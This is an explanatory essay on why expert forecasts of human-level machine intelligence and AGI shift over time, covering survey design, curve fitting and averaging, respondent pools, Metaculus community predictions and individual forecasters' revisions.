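# Why expert forecasts of human-level machine intelligence shift so fast, and whether they rest on models or on reactions to news

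## What the forecasts predict and how a median is made

In a survey in the summer of 2022, the combined answers of several hundred artificial intelligence (AI) researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the team repeated the survey about fourteen months later, in October 2023, the year was 2047, thirteen years sooner.

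Dates like these are called AI timelines. They come from surveys, online forecasting platforms, panels of practiced forecasters, individual researchers and small teams with numerical models, and dates from all of these sources have moved by years within short periods. Whether such a move reflects new knowledge depends partly on exactly what people were predicting and on how their answers were turned into a single year.

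### The events

The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, defines its main term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Respondents must leave out tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They must also judge feasibility and ignore adoption, so a machine that could replace every surgeon counts even if no hospital buys one. They also assume that science continues without major disruption.

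A smaller group of respondents was asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than workers. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so HLMI should bring about FAOL, or nearly so. Yet the 2023 answers put FAOL at 2116, 69 years after HLMI, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why. Journalists who report that experts expect human-level AI by 2047 are using the earlier of the two answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found evidence that the HLMI figure has circulated far more widely than the FAOL one.

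Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the popular term, but it has no agreed definition. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, has collected several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind proposed five levels in 2023, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", so a system can be AGI to a degree. Other definitions are based on money earned rather than abilities. Two people who give different years for AGI may therefore disagree only about what the term means.

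The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the term and forecasts narrower milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends this from coding to research as a whole. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. A SAR also needs what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments.

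Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a still broader category, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more testable criterion: the system could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

Unlike these milestones, HLMI requires machines that can do physical tasks such as wiring a house, because it covers every task. It also requires the machines to be cheaper than human workers. A forecast of SAR in 2027 therefore does not contradict a forecast of HLMI in 2047, but anyone who expects automated researchers to speed up robotics along with everything else will put the two dates much closer together.

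### A curve, and why its middle moves more than its start

A careful forecaster assigns each year a probability that the event will have happened by then, rather than picking a single date. These probabilities form a curve that rises from zero toward 100%. The median forecast is the year the curve crosses 50%. The early tail is the low part of the curve, which the surveys usually report as the year it crosses 10%.

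Between 2022 and 2023 the 10% year for HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027, while the 50% year moved thirteen years earlier. Part of the reason is that the 10% year was already close to the present and cannot move into the past. The other reason is that the curve flattens as the probability rises, so the same gain in confidence moves later dates by more years. Adamczewski reads further points off the 2023 curve, which crosses 20% in 2031 and 80% only in 2110. It climbs by almost two percentage points a year between 20% and 50%, and by about half a point a year between 50% and 80%. If every respondent became five percentage points more confident that HLMI would arrive by any given year, the 20% date would come forward by about two years, the 50% date by about three and the 80% date by about ten.

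The thirteen-year shift in the median, from 2060 to 2047, can also be expressed as a change in probability. A straight line between the two published points of the 2022 curve (10% by 2029, 50% by 2060) gives about 33% by 2047, a year to which the 2023 respondents gave 50%. The real 2022 curve probably ran somewhat above the straight line, since curves of this kind rise faster early on, so the probability for 2047 rose by perhaps fifteen percentage points. That is a substantial revision in little over a year, but it sounds less drastic than a shift of thirteen years. For a related reason, Adamczewski advises against reporting the 50% year alone and recommends giving two points on the curve.

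### Two ways to ask

AI Impacts asked the timing question in two formats and assigned each respondent to one at random. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that it will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats yield three points on a curve of probability over time, but they produced different results in 2023. The median answer was 20 years to a 50% chance in the fixed-probabilities format, and a 30% chance within 20 years in the fixed-years format. The format should not affect the answers of respondents who already have a settled curve in mind.

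The raw answers cannot be compared directly, because half of the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities. Comparing one survey with the next is also difficult, because "within 20 years" meant 2042 in one and 2043 in the other. Both problems make it necessary to draw a full curve for each person.

### From answers to one year

The method dates from the 2016 survey, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The analysts first fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. This distribution covers waiting times from zero upward and has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ. Its probability density at t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ). For each respondent, the analysts choose the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and those given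 by the distribution.

In 2023, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. For someone who gave those three answers, a gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years fits closely enough, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates.

Other people's answers fit worse, since a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot in general match three points. Adamczewski found that in the bad cases the fitted curve tends to match two points and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The aggregate barely changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

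Next comes the averaging. For each future year, the analysts take the probabilities that all the individual curves assign to it and compute their ordinary mean:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The result is the aggregate forecast, and the headline number is the year when F(t) reaches 50%. For HLMI in 2023, n was 1,714.

Averaging people's probability curves differs from averaging their dates. If two respondents have gamma curves of shape k = 1, one with a median of 10 years and the other with a median of 100, their dates average 55 years. Their averaged curve crosses 50% after only 26 years, when the first respondent's curve is at about 84% and the second's at about 16%. Similarly, the survey's aggregate median of 2047 need not be any respondent's own median. Answers of "never" also count. In 2023, Grace and colleagues entered them as 100 million years, which adds almost nothing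 to the average probability at any year of interest. If one respondent in ten says "never", the other nine therefore have to average about 56% before the aggregate reaches 50%.

Older surveys often calculated the median differently. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), asked each respondent for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, then took the middle answer. The median was 2040, while the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from the start of the survey up to 5000, so a few very late answers greatly raised the mean without changing the median.

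Data processing can also shift a date slightly. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 result as 2059, but small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060, according to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

### What "the forecast changed" can mean

A shift in forecasts naturally suggests that the same people changed their minds. Observing that requires repeated forecasts from the same people, such as a standing panel or an individual who publishes dated forecasts.

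In the AI Impacts surveys, the aggregate date can also change because different people answered, even if nobody revised a forecast. In 2022 the group invited a random half of the researchers who had published at two large conferences the year before, and 738 responded. In 2023 it invited authors from six venues, and 2,778 responded. But respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same HLMI date that year as the full sample.

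When a forecast comes from a model, its date moves when the builders rewrite the equations or change the inputs, such as by adding a new measurement or lowering their estimate of how fast computing power will grow. AI Futures Project did both in December 2025, and its median-parameter date for fully automated coding moved about five years later. Measured progress was slower than the old settings had implied, which accounted for 0.6 of those years. About two more came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated, and part of that change was a bug fix. A reader who saw only the new date could wrongly attribute the whole shift to new evidence of slower AI progress.

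### Bayes' rule, and why a reaction needs a model

For people who do change their minds, Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move them. In odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

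Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI by 2035 a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. A new AI system then solves problems that earlier systems could not. She thinks this result was 60% likely if HLMI is coming by 2035 and 20% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds become 3 to 4 and her probability rises to 43%. A colleague also starts at 20% but thinks the result was 60% likely if HLMI is coming by 2035 and 50% likely if it is not. His likelihood ratio is 1.2, so his probability rises only to 23%.

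Both have applied the rule correctly to the same news. They disagree about how strongly such a result depends on HLMI being near, and so about how AI progress works. Each has a model, though a rough and unwritten one.

A forecast can therefore rest on both a model and a reaction to news. Grace and colleagues distinguish model-based forecasts, which people calculate from explicit models, from judgment-based forecasts, which rest on expert opinion and are "not necessarily (solely)" the result of explicit models. A judgment-based forecast may thus still draw on a model. A researcher who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 and brought her date forward was reacting to news, but to move it by the right amount she needed some idea of how probable ChatGPT had been beforehand. People who build explicit models also use judgment to adjust the results. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model gave a median of late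 2030, but Eli Lifland, a member of the group, gave mid 2032 as his own, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found and because it left out possible shortages of training data.

An explicit model can put a probability for the news on record before the news arrives. In August 2026 the group published forecasts in which even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, Lifland and colleagues derived a factor of 1.7 from an estimate by METR. To calculate a likelihood ratio, we also need the probability that a rival model assigned to the same outcome. If the rival had assigned it 20%, the evidence would favor the rival by more than five to one. If the rival had assigned it 5%, the outcome would have been unlikely under both models and might be little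 help in choosing between them.

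## How far the forecasts moved between 2016 and 2026

### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has published three surveys that asked AI researchers the same HLMI question. The 2016 survey had 352 participants, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, and its median forecast was 2061. The median was 2060 (first published as 2059) in the second survey, which ran from June 12 to August 3, 2022, and 2047 in the third, which ran from October 5 to 24, 2023.

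The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months. Because time passes between surveys, the wait shortens even when the date stays the same. It was 45 years in 2016, 37 years in 2022 and 24 years in 2023.

Chance differences between the two groups of respondents probably don't explain the drop from 2022 to 2023. Grace and colleagues compared the two years' answers from people who received the fixed-probabilities format, using Yuen's test, which compares averages after trimming the extreme answers. If the two groups had the same average, a difference this large would arise about once in ten thousand times. The answers still depended heavily on the question format. In 2023 the wait was 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years in the fixed-years format, but both were shorter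 than the 37 years that the two formats together gave in 2022.

Forecasts varied almost as much by where respondents had studied as by the year of the survey. Grace and colleagues report in the preprint that, in 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents did.

The FAOL dates moved further, and in both directions. The median moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, from 2136 to 2164, while the HLMI date barely changed. It then moved 48 years earlier, to 2116, in 2023. This last shift was again too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.005). However, only 774 people answered the FAOL question in 2023, and the median lies far out on the flat part of the curve, where a few percentage points of probability correspond to decades. Compared with 2016, the 2023 respondents gave an earlier date for a 50% chance of FAOL but a later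 date for a 10% chance.

Before the FAOL question, the same respondents estimated when machines could take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. All four dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the date for AI researchers moved by 25 years, according to AI Impacts. The 2023 dates for the other three occupations were still later than the 2016 respondents had estimated.

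### Narrower milestones moved much less

The surveys also asked about individual tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a best-selling novel or building a payment website from scratch. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. In 2023, each respondent saw four of the 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

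Thirty-two tasks appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median forecast date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of 1.0 year earlier and a standard deviation of 2.0 years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, reports that respondents' forecast for writing simple Python code, for example, moved from about 2027 to 2025.

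The forecast dates for tasks moved by one year and the date for HLMI by thirteen, partly because the tasks were closer to begin with. In 2023 respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and a date that close has little room to move. If a task was ten years away in the summer of 2022, and its date came forward by one year while fourteen months went by, the remaining wait shrank by a little over a fifth. The wait for HLMI shrank by about a third, which is a larger change but nowhere near thirteen times as large.

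The longer comparison, from 2016 to 2023, is harder to explain as a general change of mind. Researchers came to expect HLMI 14 years sooner, but of the 18 tasks that already appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and 3 had earlier ones.

Forecasts of when HLMI would arrive moved a long way, but the median answers to two questions about what would happen just after it did not change. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median probability that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI was 10%. The median probability that the pace of technological progress would rise dramatically within two years of HLMI was 20%.

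### The missing fourth survey

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who has led all four, told AlexChalk in July 2025 that the results should be out soon (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). At the end of October she said again that they were coming soon (*FAQ*, 2025). In May 2026 the AI Impacts blog's list of posts still did not include them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field from April 2026, uses the 2023 survey's median of 2047 as its survey-based date for HLMI.

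The best-known expert forecast therefore still dates from October 2023. Nobody outside the project can say whether researchers' forecasts moved further in the same direction in 2024 or partly reversed.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts related questions more recently through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters (people selected for their accurate records on past forecasting questions) and members of the general public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

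The panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

Panelists first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming that it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

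These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they are earlier than ordinary medians would be. For example, an expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 overall. On a straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, the overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

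The difference between the panel's 2050 and the 2023 survey's 2047 does not show that experts have moved their forecasts three years later. The panel's AGI is in most respects easier to reach than HLMI, since the definition requires no physical skills and allows the system to cost more than a human worker. But panelists had to forecast when most of their colleagues would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be well after the system itself appeared. The two groups also differ, because the AI Impacts respondents had all published AI papers.

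The panel's AGI dates also cannot show a shift, since they come from a single wave. LEAP did repeat its question about the effect of AI on society by 2040, after about nine months. Panelists rated this effect on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the American statistician and writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

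Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and the eighth, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level.

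The same people answered twice, so this is evidence that individuals changed their minds. The average change was small, and it came from a sizable minority who changed their forecasts a lot, in opposite directions. Expecting more impact by 2040 would be consistent with expecting AGI sooner, but a panelist could also expect more from systems that fall short of AGI.

### The Metaculus questions

Surveys are taken years apart, so the most useful record of what happened in between is Metaculus, an online platform where registered users forecast events and can revise their forecasts at any time. The site combines these forecasts into a community prediction. Two of its questions have run since 2020, and people often confuse them.

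Anthony (2020) posed the easier of the two questions in January 2020, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. To qualify, a single system must be able to pass a set of tests that includes passing for a human in conversation (a Turing test), scoring well on the SAT college entrance exam, and playing a video game. "Weakly general" is a fair label, because a system could pass all of these and still be unable to do most jobs.

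In August 2020, Barnett (2020) added a harder question in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It requires a single system to meet four conditions, which Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, summarizes as a Turing test, robotic abilities, and high scores on MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects) and APPS (programming problems). 80,000 Hours criticizes this definition because the robotics condition may delay the date well past the point when AI can do remote work, and because nothing in the definition requires working independently for long periods or having new scientific ideas.

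On the harder question, the median forecast in 2020 was about 50 years away, or around 2070. On April 20, 2022, it was 2045, with a 25% chance by 2032 and a 75% chance by 2067, according to a reply in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022). Eleven months later, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported a median about ten years away, or roughly 2033. The forecast date had moved about 37 years earlier in less than three years, and about two thirds of that shift happened before the end of April 2022, more than half a year before the release of ChatGPT.

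Since then, the Metaculus median has moved back and forth within a range of a few years. It was April 2030 in early 2025 and October 2033 in mid-October 2025. By mid-March 2026 it had moved earlier, to September 2032, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki. The latest available reading, from some time between July and October 2026, is November 2030. That is seven months later than the early 2025 median, though the remaining wait is about a year shorter.

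Between late October 2025 and that latest reading, the 25% date moved only seven months earlier, from October 2028 to March 2028, while the 75% date moved almost nine years earlier, from June 2045 to October 2036. Forecasters had mainly lowered the probability they gave to late dates.

The median forecast on the weakly general question has reversed direction more often. It was 2032 in August 2020 and had risen to 2047 by October 2021, according to a commenter on *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction*. In April 2022 it dropped to 2033 within about a week. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history, but noted that the forecast had only returned to its 2020 level. By December 9, 2022, the date was October 30, 2027, according to New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022),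 and by late March 2023 it was a little over two years away.

A commenter on Leong's post fitted a trend to the predictions since the start of 2022 and found that the forecast date was moving earlier by 16 years per year. On that trend, AGI would have arrived on 31 October 2023. Instead, the forecast date began to move later. In late October 2025 it was October 2027, two years away and hardly any closer than it had been more than two and a half years earlier. Between then and the latest reading, this forecast moved by six weeks, while the forecast for the harder question moved by more than two and a half years.

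The table gives the main readings. The last column names where each figure comes from.

| Forecasters | When | Event | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | HLMI; FAOL | 2061; 2136 | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers | June–August 2022 | HLMI; FAOL | 2060; 2164 | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI; FAOL | 2047; 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
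| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus users | 2020 | General AI | about 2070 | 80,000 Hours |
| Metaculus users | April 2022 | General AI | 2045 | *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* |
| Metaculus users | March 2023 | General AI | about 2033 | Leong |
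| Metaculus users | early 2025 | General AI | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| Metaculus users | mid-October 2025 | General AI | October 2033 | Barnett |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | General AI | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Metaculus users | July–October 2026 | General AI | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| Metaculus users | August 2020 | Weakly general AI | 2032 | *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction* |
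| Metaculus users | October 2021 | Weakly general AI | 2047 | *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction* |
| Metaculus users | April 2022 | Weakly general AI | 2033 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Metaculus users | December 2022 | Weakly general AI | October 2027 | New Savanna |
| Metaculus users | March 2023 | Weakly general AI | about mid-2025 | Leong |
| Metaculus users | mid-2025 | Weakly general AI | February 2027 | Metaculus |
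| Metaculus users | late October 2025 | Weakly general AI | October 2027 | Anthony |
| Metaculus users | July–October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | Metaculus |

Groups forecasting at the same time can differ as much as these forecasts have moved over time. In a separate exercise in 2022, 33 superforecasters using the harder Metaculus definition gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. In April of that year, the date by which Metaculus users gave it a 25% chance was sixteen years earlier. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with very strong records and a particular interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030 on the same definition, which was also considerably earlier than the team's own 2022 forecasts.

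### Individual forecasters

The number of Metaculus forecasters on the harder question grew from about 1,500 in early 2025 to about 1,900 in the latest reading, so the crowd's median can move when newcomers arrive. Dated forecasts from individuals avoid that problem. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by FutureSearch, which builds AI tools for research and forecasting, collected such forecasts up to April 2026. Its chart covers thirteen people, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. It also shows the Metaculus crowd's forecast and FutureSearch's own.

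Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, with a few exceptions such as the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, for instance, went from late 2029 to mid 2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

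The comparison is imprecise. FutureSearch sought forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than humans, but admits that some people's forecasts fit this definition only loosely. Some people also changed their definition between forecasts, so a later date may refer to a more demanding milestone. FutureSearch rounded each forecast's date to one of four points, so a revision from January 2026 can appear under late 2025. The uncertainty ranges on the chart are also approximate.

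The chart also leaves out anyone who has not published at least two precise forecasts, and the statement that everyone moved to earlier dates in 2026 excludes people who left their dates unchanged that winter. The forecasts are not fully independent either, because Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and all of the forecasters can read what the others publish.

The harder Metaculus question uses the same wording for every forecaster, and its date also moved sharply earlier up to 2023, moved later by a few years during 2025, and moved earlier again in 2026. Shifting definitions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although many Metaculus users presumably follow the same forecasters and the same news.

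## The view that the shifts come from how forecasts are collected

If the wording of the question, the respondents or the method of combining answers changes between two surveys, the published forecast can shift even though nobody has changed their mind. Some of these effects are large enough to suggest that many respondents have no settled forecast and make one up on the spot. If so, a shift of thirteen years would need no special explanation.

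### The wording of the question

In the 2023 survey, the medians for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart, although the two terms describe nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from how the questions were framed. They note two differences besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. And the FAOL question came after the questions about single occupations, which ended with respondents naming a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job first may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs. The survey cannot confirm this, because everyone who answered the FAOL question had answered the occupation questions first.

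The gap appears in the answers even before curves are fitted to them. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the fixed-years format, the median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then extended that rate in a straight line. The median projection was 19 years, far closer to the 24-year forecast for HLMI than to the 93-year forecast for FAOL. The projection concerns single research areas, so it need not match either forecast.

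The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts also varied, from 75 years in 2016 to 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. If respondents had one underlying forecast and the FAOL wording added a fixed delay, the gap would have stayed the same. Part of the variation may be chance, since only 202 people gave usable FAOL answers in 2022.

The answer format has a smaller effect, but the fixed-years format still doubled the forecast wait for HLMI in 2023, from 17 years to 34, and also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in a late-2019 survey of machine learning researchers. It reports that the fixed-probabilities format shortened the wait by 57%, but that number is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to a reduction of about 43%.

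Grace and colleagues argue that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question move the answers this much, even the aggregate answer is not an accurate guide. They cite an extreme case from 2023, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Grace has since cautioned that she knows of only one observation of that effect.

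### The people who answer

Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 gave a median of 2040, and the 2016 survey gave 2061. Differences between the surveys could explain most, and perhaps all, of researchers' apparent shift toward much greater pessimism about AI progress, a change of 21 years in less than four.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* combines 170 responses from four groups: 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 72 from two conferences on AGI, 26 from the Greek association for AI and 29 from a list of the 100 most cited authors in the field. The AGI group, whose members were committed to general AI as a research goal, supplied 42% of the responses. Its median forecast was 2040, compared with 2048, 2050 and 2050 for the other three groups. Leaving out the AGI group would remove eight to ten of the 21 years.

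Müller and Bostrom also asked about an event that was easier to reach. They defined HLMI as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", while the 2016 definition required a machine to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The choice of event can change the forecast date a great deal, even within one group. In a 2009 survey that Müller and Bostrom describe, 21 attendees of an AGI conference gave 2030 for a machine that could pass third-grade exams, 2040 for one that could pass the Turing test and 2045 for one that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

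Two other differences made the older survey's date even earlier. Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probabilities format, which tends to produce earlier forecasts, and they left out answers of "never", which seven people had given for the 50% date.

The same problem affects longer comparisons. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys going back to 1972, and observed that aggregate forecast dates had moved later since 2016. But Grace and her colleagues began surveying authors from the large machine learning conferences that same year, so the later dates may partly reflect the new respondents.

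The pool of respondents changed much less between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR) to the original two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues compared the answers from the original and the new venues. The HLMI dates differed by three months and the FAOL dates by 6.3 years, so the added venues can explain at most that much of the 13-year shift in HLMI and the 48-year shift in FAOL.

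A change in where respondents had studied could have mattered more. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia, whose HLMI date was 11 years earlier, made up about 39% of the 2023 respondents whose region of study the team reported. Even if the 2022 sample had included none of them, which is hardly plausible, adding them would explain only about four years of the shift.

Self-selection is harder to assess. Only 17% of the invited researchers took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023. After the release of ChatGPT, people who expected rapid progress may have become more willing to fill in a survey about it. But the invitation described the topic only vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and just 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of these were newcomers who felt certain of HLMI by 2047, they would have raised the aggregate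 probability for that year by only about four percentage points, out of a total rise of perhaps fifteen. People who had thought less about the subject may also have self-selected, and nobody knows how the researchers who ignored the invitation would have answered.

### The way analysts combine the answers

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts and obtained a much later date from the same data. He made three changes to the calculation:

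- For each future year, he took the median of the individual probabilities instead of their mean.
- He replaced the gamma curves with his more flexible ones.
- He pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers and gave the two sets equal weight.

His reason for pooling was that readers will remember a single headline number anyway. He looked at twenty articles that cited the survey, and seven of them gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

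| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's figure for the FAOL median differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The pooled median is 26 years later than the well-known 2047 date, twice the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Nearly all of that difference comes from pooling HLMI and FAOL. When Adamczewski kept them separate, his other two changes barely changed the 50% dates. Taking the median of the probabilities matters mainly at the two ends of the curve, where it moves the dates for low probabilities later and the dates for high probabilities earlier. He is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, but has very little confidence that the median is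 better than the mean.

Zhang and colleagues tried another method, drawing a single gamma curve from the median of the respondents' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters. For the 2016 answers, this gives 2058 instead of 2061.

For narrower milestones, two comparisons with the 2016 survey give opposite results. Zhang and colleagues found that 13 of 18 tasks had earlier dates in 2019 than in 2016, although they had made the tasks harder by asking when someone would publicly achieve them rather than when they would be feasible. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had later dates than the 2016 survey for 15 of 18 tasks. Researchers may have changed their minds twice, but the reversal may not be real, because the two teams averaged the answers differently and the 2019 survey had only about 36 forecasts per task.

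Still, the choice of method can only produce a shift between two surveys if the analysts change the method between them. Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves in the same way for 2022 and 2023, with one small difference in how they replaced answers of "never". In 2022 they used the largest year that anyone else had given, and in 2023 they used 100 million years. Larger replacement values can only make the 2023 date later, so this change cannot explain why it came out earlier. Adamczewski calculated a pooled date only for 2023. A pooled date for 2022 would have been later, since both the HLMI and the FAOL curves moved toward the present.

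### Questions that do not fit together

Forecasting platforms have a related problem, because people often compare the medians of different questions. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post, compared the community's median dates for weakly general AI (then April 2026) and general AI (then January 2031), which were 57 months apart. But when a third Metaculus question asked how many months would separate weak AGI from superintelligent AI, the median was about 26. The questions may have defined weak AGI differently, but the post could not establish whether they did.

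Even with identical definitions, the numbers would not have to agree, because the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the difference. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely:

| Scenario | Weak AGI arrives in | General AI arrives in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | 11 years | 10 years |
| B | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| C | 9 years | 10 years | 1 year |

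Her median is 4 years for weak AGI and 10 years for general AI, a difference of 6 years, yet her median for the gap is 1 year. These answers are consistent, because the median gap need not equal the difference between the medians. With averages, the two are always equal. Hers are 4⅔ and 8⅔ years, and her average gap is 4 years.

People who commented on the post gave two other explanations. Different users forecast on each question, and users forget to update old forecasts. Both can affect how a series moves over time. Between October 2025 and the latest reading, the gap between the medians for weakly general and general AI shrank from about six years to a little over three. Forecasters may now expect the second system to follow the first more quickly, but the two medians cannot establish this.

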